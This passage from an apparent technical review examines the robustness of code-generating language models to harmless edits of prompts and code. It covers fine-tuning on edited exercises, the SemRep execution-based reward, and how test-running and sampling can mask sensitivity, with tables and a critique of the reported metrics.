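Most of these methods predate large language models or apply to much smaller ones. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, worked with somewhat larger code-writing models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They edited the English instructions rather than the code, changing characters (typing errors and changes of case), words (such as using synonyms) or whole sentences (such as changing the tense).

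The comparison covers three versions of each model: the original, one fine-tuned on about 30,000 programming exercises, and one fine-tuned on edited copies of the same exercises. The table gives HumanEval results averaged over six models. The last column averages the share of correct solutions that each model lost on edited prompts.

| Fine-tuning | Solved, original prompts | Solved, edited prompts | Relative loss |
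|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Ordinary exercises | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Edited exercises | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from fine-tuning on ordinary exercises. The edited exercises raised the score on edited prompts by only another half a point, and lowered the score on original prompts by one point. Relative loss overstates this gain because it also falls when a model gets worse at the original task. The average scores imply that about 60% of the further reduction in relative loss comes from the lower score on original prompts.

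Relative loss is also misleading on unseen types of edit. Liu and colleagues trained the smallest StarCoder model on word-level edits and tested it on sentence-level ones. Its relative loss was 1.75%, compared with 11.27% after ordinary fine-tuning, but it solved fewer of the edited problems (16.8%, compared with 18.9%). Its score had less room to fall, because it solved only 17.1% of the original problems, compared with 21.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

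When this model was trained on one level of edit and tested on another, it solved fewer edited problems than the model with ordinary fine-tuning in four of the six combinations. The test has only 161 problems, so a difference of two percentage points is about three problems. Still, these results show no sign that learning to cope with one kind of edit reliably helps with the others. Training on all three levels together gave steadier results. Scores on edited prompts matched or slightly exceeded those from ordinary fine-tuning in two of the three tests and were clearly higher in the third.

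Liu and colleagues did not measure sensitivity. They could have done so by changing "in ascending order" to "in descending order" in a prompt and checking whether the model's program changed with it.

### Rewards from running the program

All the methods so far rely on someone's list of edits. SemRep, which Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEMREP*, introduced in March 2026, has the model invent the edits and runs the results. In the first stage of training, the model receives a program and has to write a different one that does the same thing. Its reward is:

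Reward = α × [the new program compiles] + β × [it gives the original outputs on all tests]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The model makes several attempts at each program, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An exact copy of the original gets no reward. In the second stage, the model learns to change programs as instructed, and part of the reward is for keeping the rest of the program's behaviour the same.

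This reward penalises some meaning-changing edits without anyone having to list them. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.8, and the model changes `<` to `<=` while rewriting a loop. If a test reaches the boundary value, the model gets 0.2. If no test does, it gets the full 1.0, and training reinforces the change as if it were harmless. Li and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

They trained QwQ-32B, an open model, in this way. For comparison, they trained a second copy for the same total number of steps, but only to carry out editing instructions. They tested both on EditBench, a set of real requests to change existing code, before and after harmless edits to the code's syntax, formatting and documentation.

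| Model | Solved before edits | Solved after edits | Same result both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.9% | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| QwQ-32B, trained only on instructions | 53.7% | 50.9% | 75.0% |
| o4-mini | 57.4% | 53.7% | 83.3% |
| SemRep | 57.4% | 53.7% | 88.9% |

SemRep's result flipped on 12 of the 108 tasks, compared with 27 for the copy trained only on instructions. But its average loss from the edits was no smaller, at 3.7 points compared with 2.8. The table doesn't compare repeated runs on unedited tasks, so some of the flips may be due to chance.

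The paper's headline claim is a 6.7% improvement in robustness over the fine-tuned baseline, but that figure matches the improvement over o4-mini (88.89/83.33 = 1.067). The lead over the baseline is 13.9 percentage points, so the headline figure seems too low. The lead over o4-mini is only six tasks.

SemRep's accuracy on unedited tasks rose. The model generated its own rewrites during training, and some may have resembled the test edits, so it is unclear whether those edits were new to it. Li and colleagues also did not test whether SemRep detects edits that change the behaviour of the input programs.

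### What the model has learned and what the system checks

SemRep also writes equivalent programs when it carries out a request. It checks these candidates against the tests and only then makes the requested change. In one task, it had to make a series of calls run in parallel. A direct attempt returned the results in the order the calls finished, which broke the link between each result and its model. SemRep first moved each call into a helper function, then ran the calls in parallel and kept the original order.

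Li and colleagues measured the effects of the special training and the extra step separately. The baseline solved 58 of the 108 unedited tasks. Adding only the extra step raised that to 61, adding only the training raised it to 60, and adding both raised it to 62. These differences are too small to show which contributed more, but the gain from the extra step alone shows that a system can improve without its model learning anything new about equivalence.

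Sampling several answers and testing each one can hide most of a model's sensitivity to renaming. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time, but only 50% of the time after a renaming, the loss is 20 points. With five independent attempts and a perfect set of tests, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 99.8% before the renaming (1 − 0.3⁵) and 96.9% after it (1 − 0.5⁵). The loss is now about 3 points, although the model depends on the names as much as before.

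Running the code is an even more direct way to answer output-prediction questions. The interpreter returns the right value whatever the variables are called, and a different value if an edit changes the result. A system that runs the code is therefore both robust and sensitive on that input, even if its model has learned only shortcuts. This may help explain why coding agents' performance fell little on average in the two studies described earlier, though neither tested this explanation directly.

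Longer reasoning falls between learning and checking. A model that writes down the value of each variable after each step has less need to guess from names, but it carries out every step itself and can make mistakes. GPT-5.2's conflicting results on renamed programs, described earlier, are consistent with a benefit from reasoning but don't establish one. QwQ-32B, the model SemRep starts from, reasons at length before answering, and its results still changed on 25 of the 108 tasks after harmless edits.

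For someone who only wants a working program, it may not matter whether the model or the tests caught a mistake. The difference becomes important when a system can't run the code, for example because it has only a fragment, or when no test reaches the changed line. The answer then depends on what the model itself has learned.
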